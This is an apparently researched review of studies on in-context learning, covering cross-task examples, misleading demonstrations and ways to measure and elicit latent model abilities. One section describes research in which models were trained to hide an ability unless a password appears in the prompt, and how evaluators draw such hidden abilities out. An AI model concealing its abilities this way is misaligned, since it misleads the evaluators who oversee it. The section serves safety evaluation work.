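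Models with more computer code in their training data generally did better on the changed sentences. Mueller and colleagues suggest that training on code gets a model used to nested structures and long-range dependencies. This is plausible, but the models they compared also differed in other ways. CodeLlama, with 34 billion weights, beat the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on the question task, though there was no clear difference between them on the tense task. CodeLlama had also been instruction-tuned and trained on 500 billion extra tokens, while the Llama 2 they ran was a compressed base model.

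The advantage from code also disappeared in a third test, on whether one sentence follows from another. The eight examples came from MNLI and the test questions from HANS, whose sentence pairs are built to mislead a model that relies on shared words. For instance, "The judge near the actor slept" contains all the words of "The actor slept" without implying it. The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of the models:

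| Model | Answers only, follows | Answers only, doesn't follow | With steps, follows | With steps, doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 56 | 82 | 99 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | 92 | 81 | 97 | 59 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82 | 39 | 8 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 97 | 64 | 97 | 58 |
| Llama 2 | 94 | 68 | 98 | 51 |
| CodeLlama | 89 | 69 | 68 | 79 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that reasoning steps can make models rely more on shared words. With steps, GPT-3 answered "follows" almost every time. But a preference for that label would give the same scores, because the two sentences in every HANS pair share their words. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 8 and 9 per cent on the two kinds of pair when it used steps. Guessing between the two labels would score about 50 per cent on each kind, so the scorer probably found no label in most of the model's answers.

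### Nine formal tasks and up to 100 examples

Eight examples may be too few to identify a rule. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) reports a much larger experiment that gave models up to 100. It covered nine tasks and four instruction-tuned models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE), with 1.89 million predictions from each model.

De Wynter takes a definition of learning from computational learning theory. A learner f has learned a task if its error rate is probably small on any other set of cases E, whatever distribution they come from:

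Pr[error(f, E) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the error rate we tolerate, and δ is the risk we accept of exceeding it. In the usual version of this theory, the training and test cases come from the same distribution. De Wynter's version allows their distributions to differ, which makes it a much stricter standard.

The questions came from small random programs that generated strings of symbols, mazes or graphs. Changing the programs' probabilities produced five test sets at increasing distances from the examples. In most tasks, the more distant questions were also longer. The accuracies below are averages over the models, for the best combination of prompt and number of examples:

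| Task | Best average accuracy (%) | Examples used | Average characters, nearest to farthest test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a string have an even number of zeros? | 80 | 100 | 18 to 17 |
| Does a string contain "abcabb"? | 94 | 50 | 40 to 179 |
| Is one half of a string the reverse of the other? | 61 | 100 | 86 to 567 |
| Do these operations on a stack give this result? | 73 | 50 | 97 to 263 |
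| Does a path visit every point of a graph once? | 89 | 100 | 695 to 851 |
| Do these moves fill the gap in a maze path? | 77 | 100 | 174 to 178 |
| Do these moves solve the maze? | 63 | 50 | 429 to 498 |
| Is a vending machine's final balance right? | 81 | 10 | 105 to 128 |
| What is the final balance? | 16 | 5 | not given |

De Wynter gave 5 per cent of the cases a wrong label to guard against memorised answers, so a model that followed the rule perfectly would score about 95 per cent. By that standard, the models solved the search for "abcabb". Their scores on reversed strings and whole mazes were little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

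Seven of the nine tasks needed 50 or 100 examples to reach their best average. With that many examples, the wording of the instruction sometimes stopped mattering. When random words replaced the instruction on the even-zeros task, the models still averaged 80 per cent with 100 examples, so they must have worked out the task from the examples. On the graph task, however, random words lowered the best average from 89 to 68 per cent.

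Accuracy fell as the test questions became less like the examples, and it fell most with chain-of-thought prompts. With those prompts, it dropped by an average of 1.4 points for each step to a more distant test set, or between 5 and 6 points over the whole range. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped by about 11 points. With the other prompts, accuracy dropped by only about 2 points over the same range. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense but isn't robust, because models pick up regularities in the prompt that don't hold elsewhere.

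The output limit of 1,024 tokens may explain much of the loss with chain of thought. The worked solutions for the "abcabb" task give each character of the string its own line of roughly 20 tokens. A string of 40 characters, the average in the nearest test set, therefore needs about 800 tokens, but one of 179 characters, the average in the farthest, needs about 3,600. On the longer string, a model that followed the examples faithfully would reach the limit before giving an answer and be marked wrong. De Wynter also found that when unreadable outputs were excluded, chain of thought's sensitivity to the change in questions was hard to see. Repeating the runs with a higher limit would show how much of the loss remains.

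Conventional machine-learning methods did not meet the strict definition either. De Wynter trained simple models, such as decision trees, on 2,000 cases, and their accuracy also fell on the more distant questions in every task except even zeros. De Wynter did not test reasoning models because users can't control how these models reason, but expects them to do better on these tasks and still have trouble with distant questions.

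### Simple examples for harder questions

People often write simple examples and hope they will help with harder questions. Sun and Saparov tested this in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (September 2025), using puzzles about invented categories. The model reads some facts and has to propose missing facts that explain a set of observations. For example, the facts are that rompuses and sarpers are both dalpists, Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper, and Jerry is a dalpist. The observations are that all three are rainy, and the simplest explanation is that all dalpists are rainy.

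The categories form a tree, and a taller tree makes a harder puzzle. The main test puzzles also had an average of 3.0 missing facts at height one and 6.6 at height four. Without examples, most models' accuracy fell from above 80 per cent at height one to below 50 per cent at height two.

Sun and Saparov then added eight worked examples to the prompt. The models found the simplest explanation more often at heights three and four when the examples' trees were as tall as the one in the question. They did not improve significantly when the examples all had trees of height one. But with only 100 questions in each condition, each score is uncertain by up to 10 points either way, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

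The simple examples also left out part of what the harder puzzles require. A tree of height one has a single category, so the solver never has to choose between a general explanation and several specific ones. Each example was also missing only one fact, so none showed how to divide the observations among several explanations. Someone who had seen only these examples might not know to look for the simplest explanation, since the prompts printed in the paper ask only for hypotheses that explain all the observations. Examples with taller trees may have helped by making this requirement clear. If so, stating it in the instruction might help as much.

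Adding examples of tall trees with one missing fact and short trees with several could separate these effects. If the tall trees helped even with one missing fact, that would mean the models need to see the choice between levels. If the short trees with several missing facts helped, Sun and Saparov's simple examples would have failed because they showed too little of the task, and better-chosen simple examples could fix the problem.

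## Test with examples from another task or domain

A tester can also keep the test questions the same and take the examples from a different task. If worked arithmetic problems help a model with logic puzzles, the gain must come from something the two tasks share. That could be a procedure, such as deriving intermediate facts in order, or just the layout of the answer.

For the film benchmark, a tester might use kitchen inspections in which any violation means a fail:

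```
Inspection: Spotless kitchen, fresh food, one broken fridge.
Result: fail

Inspection: Clean floors, trained staff, everything in order.
Result: pass

Review: The plot drags, but the last half hour is superb.
Sentiment:
```

In both tasks, a single fault decides the outcome. If the model now labels more mixed film reviews correctly, it may have carried that rule over from the inspection examples. But those examples also show that a short text gets a one-word answer, and picking up that format could raise the score by itself.

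A format-only control separates these explanations. It keeps the layout and the one-word answers but drops the shared rule, for instance by pairing words with their parts of speech. Then

gain from the shared rule = score(related examples) − score(unrelated examples in the same layout)

If the model scores 60 per cent with no examples, 70 with part-of-speech examples and 72 with inspection examples, the shared rule accounts for at most about 2 of the 12 points gained. All three scores are needed because unrelated examples can also lower performance, as they did when Min and colleagues used unrelated text as inputs. If there is no gain, the result is harder to interpret, because the model isn't told that film reviews follow the inspectors' rule, and a careful person might assume that they don't.

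### A gain that came from permitted answers

In *Language Models can Exploit Cross-Task In-context Learning for Data-Scarce Novel Tasks*, Chatterjee, Tanwar and colleagues (2024) gave models a description and one example of a source task, then a description of a different target task and a question from it. The ten source tasks included sorting news and tagging parts of speech. Four of the five target tasks were multiple-choice tests, and the fifth was judging the sentiment of financial news. Averaged over the 50 pairings, the example raised accuracy by 107 per cent for LLaMA-2 7B, 18.6 per cent for LLaMA-2 13B and 3.2 per cent for GPT-3.5.

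The smallest model's zero-shot scores look suspicious. It got 4.6 per cent on ARC-Challenge, where guessing among four options would give about 25, so most of its outputs can't have been permitted letters at all. Chatterjee and colleagues also ran the LLaMA-2 models with their output restricted to the permitted answers. These averages, in per cent correct, follow from their scores:

| Model and output | No example | One example from another task |
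|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, unrestricted | 18.4 | 38.1 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, permitted answers only | 41.6 | 41.3 |
| LLaMA-2 13B, unrestricted | 47.5 | 56.4 |
| LLaMA-2 13B, permitted answers only | 58.2 | 60.6 |

The restriction eliminates the smaller model's gain and cuts the larger one's from 9 points to 2, so most of the average gain came from format matching. A ratio of gains, like the transfer ratio in the previous section, would not have shown this. One example from the target task raised LLaMA-2 7B's unrestricted score to 45.2 per cent, so examples from other tasks produced (38.1 − 18.4) / (45.2 − 18.4), or 74 per cent, of that gain.

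Some real changes don't show in the averages. When only permitted answers were considered, LLaMA-2 7B rose from 36.3 to 53.9 per cent on the financial news. Its zero-shot score was close to chance for three labels, and examples from every source task raised it, even part-of-speech tagging. Tagging examples contain little information about financial sentiment, so the examples may have helped by weakening the model's preference for one label.

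On SciQ, a set of science questions, the same model's score fell from 59.6 to 43.7 per cent. Source tasks with lettered options raised its score by 2 to 6 points, while all the others lowered it. So a difference in the kind of answer lowered the score even when the model could give only valid answers. When output was unrestricted, the models sometimes copied the source task's answers. After a part-of-speech tagging example, LLaMA-2 13B labelled a financial sentence with a string of tags.

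A better fit to the format can still be useful. Chatterjee and colleagues used examples from other tasks to label eight questions from the target task, then put those questions and their guessed labels into a new prompt. LLaMA-2 7B scored 48.5 per cent with the guessed labels and 47.6 per cent with the true ones. *From Cross-Task Examples to In-Task Prompts* (2025) develops the same idea.

### Arithmetic examples for logic puzzles

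Liu, Li and colleagues (April 2026), in *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, tested whether worked solutions from one subject can improve a model's reasoning in another. They used GSM8K and five logic benchmarks, with 12 models of 3 to 32 billion weights. For each question, they chose examples from another benchmark in one of three ways: by shared words, by similarity of meaning, or by also checking which examples made the question's text easier for the model to predict. The instructions specified brief reasoning and a closing line with the final answer, so even the zero-shot prompt stated the format.

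The largest gains were on LogicalDeduction, a set of multiple-choice deduction puzzles. These are the changes from zero-shot, in points, when the researchers chose examples by meaning:

| Source of the examples | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA (logic) | +2.0 | +5.7 | +10.3 |
| FOLIO (logic) | −2.3 | +4.7 | +8.3 |
| ProofWriter (logic) | +0.3 | +5.3 | +12.3 |
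| GSM8K (arithmetic) | +0.3 | +2.0 | +8.3 |

The gains were smaller on other target tasks. Examples from logic changed Gemma 3 27B's GSM8K score by at most half a point, but that score was already 93 per cent.

Liu and colleagues conclude that there is an "example absorption threshold". Models with 12 billion weights or more usually benefit from examples in another domain, while results for those with 3 to 7 billion are unstable. The Gemma results fit this, but the wider evidence is weaker. Across their experiments, model size had a correlation of only 0.21 with how steadily accuracy rose as they added examples, so it accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation. A gradual improvement with size, without a threshold, would also produce such a correlation. The product of the numbers of answer options in the source and target tasks was a better predictor, with a rank correlation of −0.39.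 Liu and colleagues call this product task complexity, but it also measures how the answer formats differ.

Some of the small models' instability may be noise. Gemma 3 4B's zero-shot score on LogicalDeduction can't depend on which examples the researchers later added, but subtracting the reported gains from the final scores gives a baseline of 56 per cent in one row and 63 per cent in another.

### Did the examples repair the reasoning?

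To explain the gains, Liu and colleagues collected the LogicalDeduction questions that Gemma 3 27B got wrong without examples and right with them. They used DeepSeek-V3 to sort these questions and their examples by the shape of the reasoning: a single chain, a branching argument, an argument with a blocking condition, or something else. They conclude that examples with a compatible structure corrected faulty reasoning, for instance by restoring a missing step.

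This analysis leaves out the questions that stayed wrong and those that went from right to wrong when the examples were added. Most of the retrieved examples were simple chains, so many would match a chain-shaped question whether or not the match helped. Matches would support the repair account only if they were more common among the repaired questions than among those that stayed wrong. The sample also seems small, since the percentages quoted in the text are all multiples of 1/38.

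One of the corrected answers printed in the paper is also unconvincing. Bonnie belongs to a club where every member either performs in talent shows or is inactive, and every inactive member chaperones dances. It follows that Bonnie performs or chaperones. After an arithmetic example about students learning from home, the model called this conclusion false on the grounds that it led to a contradiction, and chose the letter that the paper counts as correct. The premises contain no such contradiction, so the example changed the answer without making the reasoning valid.

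Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they define repair heuristically and have no formal measure of structure. A more direct test would give each question one example that shares its structure and another that doesn't, matched for length and layout. Another useful test would keep the arithmetic examples' questions and answers but give every example the same copied reasoning, as Chung and colleagues did within mathematics. If the gain on logic puzzles remained, the particular reasoning steps could not have caused it.

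Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective In-context Cross-domain Knowledge Transfer via Domain-invariant-neurons-based Retrieval*, tried to find structurally similar examples by comparing activity inside the model. They wanted to use only neurons that behave alike in both domains. The rule printed in the paper can't select any neurons, because it requires a neuron's average activity to be above the pooled average in both domains or below it in both, and the pooled average always lies between the two domains' averages. Their program must therefore use a different rule.

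With two examples per prompt, the average gains over zero-shot were 0.4 to 2.0 points, which Yan and colleagues call modest. The largest single gain came when arithmetic examples raised Llama 3.1 8B from 56.3 to 63.3 per cent on FOLIO. That model has about 8 billion weights, so its gain is hard to reconcile with a threshold near 12 billion. In a separate comparison, the same model scored 62.7 per cent with their method and 60.3 per cent when they chose the examples using random neurons. So more than half of the gain did not require the special neurons, though random neurons still provide a rough measure of similarity.

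Neither study gives the models unrelated examples in the same layout, so the large models' gains on logic puzzles could come from longer or more careful reasoning that almost any worked solution would have prompted. The gains are too large to dismiss, and they are less likely to be only a scoring effect because the models are told the answer format.

### From one artificial language to another

Logic puzzles and arithmetic are familiar to language models. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) invented languages to keep prior knowledge out of the test. A grammar generates strings of symbols through several layers of rules. At the lowest layer, for instance, one rule produces either "3 1" or "1 2 3", each half the time. The prompt contains only valid strings with separators between them, so the model has no instructions to follow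 or labels to copy.

To test what a model has learned, they measure how surprising it finds a new string s:

loss(s) = −(1/|s|) · Σᵢ log p(sᵢ | examples, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

They then compare valid strings with invalid ones that differ from a valid string by a single edit. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen valid string has a lower loss than a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

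The 18 base models had between 0.5 and 13 billion weights. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the average score was 0.78 for the Qwen family and 0.59 for Llama 3. Larger models were not always better, since Mistral-7B beat a version with 12 billion weights. Fine-tuning brought every model above 0.99 with enough strings, such as 512. With equal numbers of strings, fine-tuning beat in-context learning for most models, although Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B came close with in-context learning alone.

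To test transfer, Ghosh and colleagues taught the models one language and tested them on five others, made by changing one to five rules of its grammar. Both methods did well only on the nearest language, and about equally well overall. The old rule still gives the right answer for a longer film review or a taller stack of blocks, but here the rules change, and nothing in the prompt reveals the new ones. A model that had learned the first language perfectly should therefore treat many strings from a distant language as ungrammatical. The result shows how quickly the benefit disappears as the rules diverge, but it can't show that the model failed to learn an abstract pattern.

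Ghosh and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5-7B on two grammars written in digits, Latin letters or tokens that models had hardly seen in training. Changing the symbols affected in-context learning more than changing the grammar did, and learning was worst with the rare tokens. The prompt and the test used the same symbols, so those poor results weren't a failure of transfer. A model may therefore miss a pattern in unfamiliar symbols that it could learn in familiar ones. A study could test whether the grammar itself can transfer by giving examples in digits, a key that matches digits to letters, and test strings in letters.

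When Ghosh and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompt examples on MNLI, a natural-language dataset, fine-tuning generalised better to a different distribution. They attribute this to poorly defined distributions and possible leakage of test data into training. They also recommend examples over fine-tuning for unfamiliar languages, arguing that unchanged weights preserve general abilities, but the two methods tied in their own tests on artificial languages.

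### Correct examples that mislead

A small change to the examples can do more damage than a change of subject. In one experiment, *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* used 32 labelled film reviews and edited their wording to reverse the sentiment. "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" became "I can't say …", and its label changed from positive to negative. The task was still sentiment and every label was still right. The models could only answer with one of the two labels, so unreadable answers can't explain the results, shown here in per cent correct:

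| Model and test reviews | No examples | Ordinary examples | Edited examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ordinary reviews | 96.4 | 100.0 | 56.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, edited reviews | 93.6 | 48.0 | 88.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary reviews | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, edited reviews | 79.1 | 37.3 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, ordinary reviews | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, edited reviews | 91.8 | 96.7 | 99.8 |

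Qwen2.5-32B's score of 37.3 per cent on edited reviews is worse than guessing. A model can fit ordinary examples either by judging the whole sentence or by looking only for words like "wonderful". If it does the second, it will get "I can't say … wonderful" wrong. When all the examples are edited, "wonderful" goes with "negative", and Llama-2-7B apparently carries that over to ordinary reviews. A mix of ordinary and edited examples rules out treating "wonderful" as a sign of either label. With a quarter of the examples edited, Qwen2.5-32B's score on edited reviews rose to 85.2 per cent.

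Unrelated sentences did much less harm than the edited examples. Llama-2-7B scored 85.6 per cent on ordinary reviews when facts such as "The sun rises in the east" replaced all the example reviews, but only 56.9 per cent with the edited examples. So the edited examples did more than stop the model recognising the task. The paper argues that they change which evidence a model uses to interpret a new question, and that they should help when the questions are edited in the same way. They did help most models, but Qwen3.5-2B's score on edited reviews fell from 58.2 per cent with no examples to 15.8 per cent with matching ones.

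The paper's ProverQA experiment, with its irrelevant facts and shuffled premises, used a milder change. On the hard questions, Qwen2.5-14B fell 6.9 points, from 74.5 to 67.6 per cent, and Qwen2.5-72B fell 3.7 points, from 75.2 to 71.5. The paper gives these as relative drops of 9.3 and 4.9 per cent. The smaller model kept 62 per cent of its gain over zero-shot, and the larger one kept 77 per cent. Qwen3.5-27B lost only half a point.

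The effect of distractions also depends on how hard the problems are. The distracting facts made almost no difference on ProverQA's easy questions. On the harder of two sets of arithmetic problems, irrelevant numbers in the examples cut Llama-2-7B's score from 50.5 to 28.2 per cent but did not lower the scores of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions.

### Which differences matter

Large models seem to lose relatively little when the examples come from a different subject, at least between arithmetic and logic. Small models lose more when the examples use a different kind of answer, as LLaMA-2 7B did on science questions. Changing the rule removes most of the examples' benefit after a step or two, as expected if the model had learned the original rule. The largest losses came from examples whose wording linked the right labels to a misleading cue.

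The studies disagree about whether examples should resemble the question. Chatterjee and colleagues found that examples chosen at random did much worse than similar ones. Some of the random examples led to scores of zero, which suggests that the models gave no permitted answers. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference overall between choosing examples by shared words and choosing them by meaning, with average scores of 66.7 and 66.6 per cent. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, a few edited reviews did less harm when they looked less like the originals. Similarity may help a model recognise a task but hurt its performance when two similar sentences need different answers.

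The two studies also disagree about model size. Liu and colleagues see a threshold, while Ghosh and colleagues found that size helped in some model families but not in others. Training may matter as much as size. The distracting facts lowered Gemma-4-4B's score on ProverQA's hard questions by 0.2 points, far less than they lowered the score of Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger but older model.

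## Tell apart drawing out an ability and teaching one

Suppose a model spots malicious computer commands 55 per cent of the time without examples and 85 per cent with them. If the examples drew out an ability the model already had, which researchers call elicitation, anyone who finds a suitable prompt can use that ability. If the examples taught the ability, a user also has to supply the knowledge they contain. This distinction is close to the one between task recognition and task learning, but it also applies to fine-tuning, the method used in most attempts to measure it.

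### Why assessors need to know

Evaluators may underestimate or overestimate a model's abilities. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that hidden abilities have been found in many models, sometimes long after release. They trained models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to draw it out without the password. According to a summary of the paper, fine-tuning worked best and few-shot prompting worked fairly well. So a model that fails even with examples in its prompt may still have the ability.

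A high few-shot score can overstate how well a product will work. This can happen when a model needs 25 examples to sort insurance claims well, but the finished product sends it one claim at a time with no examples.

The EU AI Code of Practice covers both errors. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use methods that minimise under-elicitation and match both the skills of potential misusers and the model's expected use. These aims can require different prompts, since someone planning misuse might collect a hundred examples or fine-tune the model, while an ordinary user types a question. It seems sensible to report a separate score for each kind of user.

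### Counting what a model learns in bits

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much a model learns from fine-tuning. In its thought experiment, Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same unlabelled film reviews. Alice also has the labels and sends them to Bob one at a time, in a code that uses fewer bits for labels the model expects. After each label, both train their copies on it. A label to which the model gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a label given 50 per cent takes 1 bit and one given 25 per cent takes 2.

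Part of that total is unavoidable, because even the trained model will not predict new labels perfectly. Excess description length is what remains after subtracting that part:

EDL = Σᵢ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ) − n · L

Here pᵢ₋₁ is the model's prediction after training on the first i − 1 examples, n is the number of examples, and L is the average cost of a new label once training has finished. In an invented case with three reviews:

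| Review | Probability of its label before training on it | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 2 |
| 2 | 50% | 1 |
| 3 | 50% | 1 |

If new labels cost an average of 0.5 bits after training, then

EDL = (2 + 1 + 1) − 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 bits

The model has learned 2.5 bits of information that help it predict labels it has not seen. This figure could change with the order of the reviews or the learning rate, so comparisons need to use the same training procedure and preferably several review orders.

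With random labels, EDL should be close to zero. If the model starts at 50 per cent for each of two labels, three random labels take 3 bits to encode, and new ones still take 1 bit each, so EDL = 3 − 3 × 1 = 0. The model may memorise the three labels, but that doesn't help it predict the next review's label.

This assumes that the model already knows which labels are allowed. Suppose instead that it starts by giving "positive" and "negative" a probability of 25 per cent each, and the other half to words like "mixed". Random labels can still teach it to use only those two labels. The three labels again take 2, 1 and 1 bits to encode, and new labels take 1 bit each, which leaves an EDL of 1 bit. That bit comes from format matching, and the EDL stays at about 1 bit however many random labels follow. So about 1 of the 2.5 bits in the table came from learning the label space, and 1.5 from learning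 how labels go with reviews.

### Why format comes first

A model learns format quickly because it is the same in every example. Suppose each answer has to begin with "The answer is". In another invented case, that wording costs 6 bits at first and the cost falls evenly to zero over 4 examples. The answer itself costs 2 bits and takes 400 examples to learn. This is the EDL divided by the number of examples:

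| Examples | From format | From ability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.01 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 0.01 | 3.76 |
| 40 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 400 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 4,000 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A tester who stopped at 40 examples would see rapid learning and then a decline, and might conclude that the model had nothing more to learn. Donoway and colleagues describe the early part of this curve as a fall in their main text and as a rise in their appendix. Both can be right, since the total here rises up to 4 examples and then drops. They advise counting only the bits used for the answer itself, or teaching the format beforehand, for example with a few-shot prompt.

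Once the effect of format is removed, the curve of EDL per example should help to distinguish drawing out an ability from teaching one. If the model already has the ability, the first examples produce most of the improvement, and EDL per example falls from the start. If the model has to learn many separate facts, EDL per example rises at first, because each new fact makes more of the later questions predictable.

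A single example can be enough to draw out an ability. Suppose a model could apply any of eight labelling rules and considers them equally likely. Only the complaint rule would label the review with the lovely songs "negative". The model gives that label a probability of one in eight, so it costs 3 bits, and afterwards only one rule is left. The label didn't have to explain the rule, only to pick it out. (Donoway and colleagues say that one two-way label can add at most 1 bit to EDL, but that limit holds only on average. A surprising label can add more.)

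Experiments on language models fit this picture. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits from one example can often bring a model to a large part of its best performance, while teaching an ability takes orders of magnitude more information to reach a comparable level. Donoway and colleagues also report that when they first taught models a skill, such as multiplication, a task that needed it required 10 to 100 times less information. This is better evidence than the curves alone, because the researchers decided which models had the ability.

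Other researchers limit how many weights can change during training. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half the gap between a base model and a fully fine-tuned one. So few weights can hardly store a new skill. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) divides a model's score after this restricted training by its score after unrestricted training. Because some behaviours may be easy to learn from scratch, it compares the ratio with that of similar models believed not to have the behaviour.

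A high EDL doesn't show that the model has understood the task, because a shortcut that works on the test questions raises it too.

### What carries over to prompts

The same calculation works for examples in a prompt, though Donoway and colleagues apply it only to fine-tuning. A tester can add the examples one at a time, record the probability of each label before revealing it, and then measure the average negative log probability of new labels with all the examples in the prompt. Alice and Bob would extend their prompts instead of training their copies. The log probabilities from Kossen and colleagues' random-label experiments are the kind of measurement needed. The method requires access to the model's probabilities.

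The interpretation of EDL carries over less well to prompts. Fine-tuning stores the bits in the weights, so it makes sense to ask how many bits each weight can hold. A prompt doesn't change the weights, and its effect ends with the prompt. Donoway and colleagues' proof that EDL is never negative on average also assumes that no training step makes predictions on new questions worse on average. Examples in a prompt break that assumption quite often, as when a run of "cat" labels stopped models from recognising dogs. A negative EDL would then mean that later examples had undone some of the benefit of earlier ones.

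There is also no evidence here that the rising and falling curves mean the same thing in a prompt. A curve could flatten because the model already had the ability, or because it uses long prompts poorly.

### Labels that predict one another

Another way to find out what a model already knows is to withhold the correct labels and let it produce its own. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do this with internal coherence maximization. It searches for labels that the model can predict from one another without contradiction, by maximising

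U = α · Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled items) − number of contradictions

The constant α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions. Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with four statements to mark true or false:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

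Labelling the four claims false, true, false, true follows a single idea of harmlessness. If the model gives each label a probability of 90 per cent after seeing the other three (an invented figure), the base-2 logarithms of those probabilities add up to −0.6. Labels that favoured both honesty and cheating would fit no single idea, and at 50 per cent each the sum would be −4. Labelling all four claims true might be just as predictable as the best answer, but it would produce two contradictions.

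The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an item, gives it the label the model finds most probable in view of the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises, and early on it sometimes keeps a change that lowers U, to avoid getting stuck. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3 base models on the finished labels. These are the accuracies in per cent, next to those from training on correct labels and on labels by GPT-4o:

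| Task | Correct labels | Model's own labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a GSM8K problem right? | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question true? | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 |

The base models' zero-shot accuracy was about 48 per cent on GSM8K and 60 per cent on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Nobody told the models which answers were right, so most of the gain must have come from abilities they already had, which an assessor looking only at the zero-shot score would have missed.

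The method does get some outside help. On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, it includes the rule that two different answers to a question can't both be true. When Wen and colleagues removed the rule against contradictions for Alpaca's pairs of replies, the search nearly always gave every item the same label.

They also tested the method's limits with a preference that no model could guess. In each pair, they counted the poem that mentioned the sun as the better one, but the instruction asked only which poem was better. Internal coherence maximization did no better than guessing. It can draw out only concepts that are already prominent in the model, so a private preference has to be supplied from outside.

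It would probably fail on the film benchmark's complaint rule too, because a model might label every mixed review by its overall tone, and those labels would predict one another very well. Comparing a prompt that uses the model's own labels with one that uses the correct labels would then roughly measure how much the model learned from the correct ones.

### Four prompts on harder data

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, included that comparison in a wider test of such methods. They used four kinds of prompt:

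| Prompt | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Nothing beyond the instruction |
| Examples with random labels | The inputs, the layout and the label space |
| Examples labelled by the model | The model's own view of the task |
| Examples with correct labels | Information from outside the model |

They had the model label the examples, put those labels into new prompts, and repeated the process several times. Shrivastava and colleagues had found that this method takes much less compute than internal coherence maximization and is about as accurate. Answers in the experiment were scored by their probability, so easier extraction of answers can't explain any gains.

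Canavan and colleagues also tested linear probes, which compute a truth score as a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model. They fitted the weights of some probes without labels, by finding a direction that separates a statement marked true from the same statement marked false.

They argue that the datasets in earlier work made such methods look too good, for three reasons. Truth was the most prominent feature in the data, the training sets had about as many true items as false ones, and every item had a definite answer. They built datasets that each lacked one of these properties:

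| Change to the data | Result |
|---|---|
| A note that a professor favours one of two arithmetic answers, chosen at random | Most methods lost more than 10 points |
| Extra punctuation in one of the two solutions | Most stayed within 5 points |
| One solution in the past or future tense | Most stayed within 2 points |
| Training on command sequences that are 99 or 100 per cent safe | Only one method scored above 0.75 |
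| Political opinions mixed with arithmetic | Relative confidence on arithmetic was below 60 per cent |

The score for command sequences is how often a method ranks a safe sequence above a malicious one, and guessing would score 0.5. Relative confidence is the share of the total spread in truth scores that comes from the arithmetic items. It is 50 per cent if a method spreads its scores equally on opinions and arithmetic, and approaches 100 per cent if the opinions all get middling scores, as they should.

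The professor's note is the most useful case for separating what a model can do from what a method draws out. The same models did better on the same problems without the note, so they had the ability and the methods failed to draw it out. A low score with self-labelled examples is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

Plain instructions often failed to direct the methods to the right feature. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, every method except some combinations of many probes gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, only the self-labelled prompt clearly avoided judging their toxicity instead.

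That prompt did badly on the political opinions, though. Canavan and colleagues explain in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a blog post on the same work, that it ended up with all the politically liberal answers marked as correct. Such labels predict one another well, but that doesn't make them true. In the prompt with correct labels, the researchers marked the opinions "indeterminate", which gave the model information it could not get from its own labels.

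All these results come from Llama 3.1 base models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning. A model that could first work through the arithmetic might be less influenced by the professor.

### From easy questions to hard ones

If assessors can't label the hard questions, they can use correct labels on easy ones and hope the benefit carries over. Canavan and colleagues trained a linear probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to the harder datasets. Only this probe scored above 0.75 when the training commands were mostly safe, because it wasn't trained on them. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but only 0.67 with the 8-billion one.

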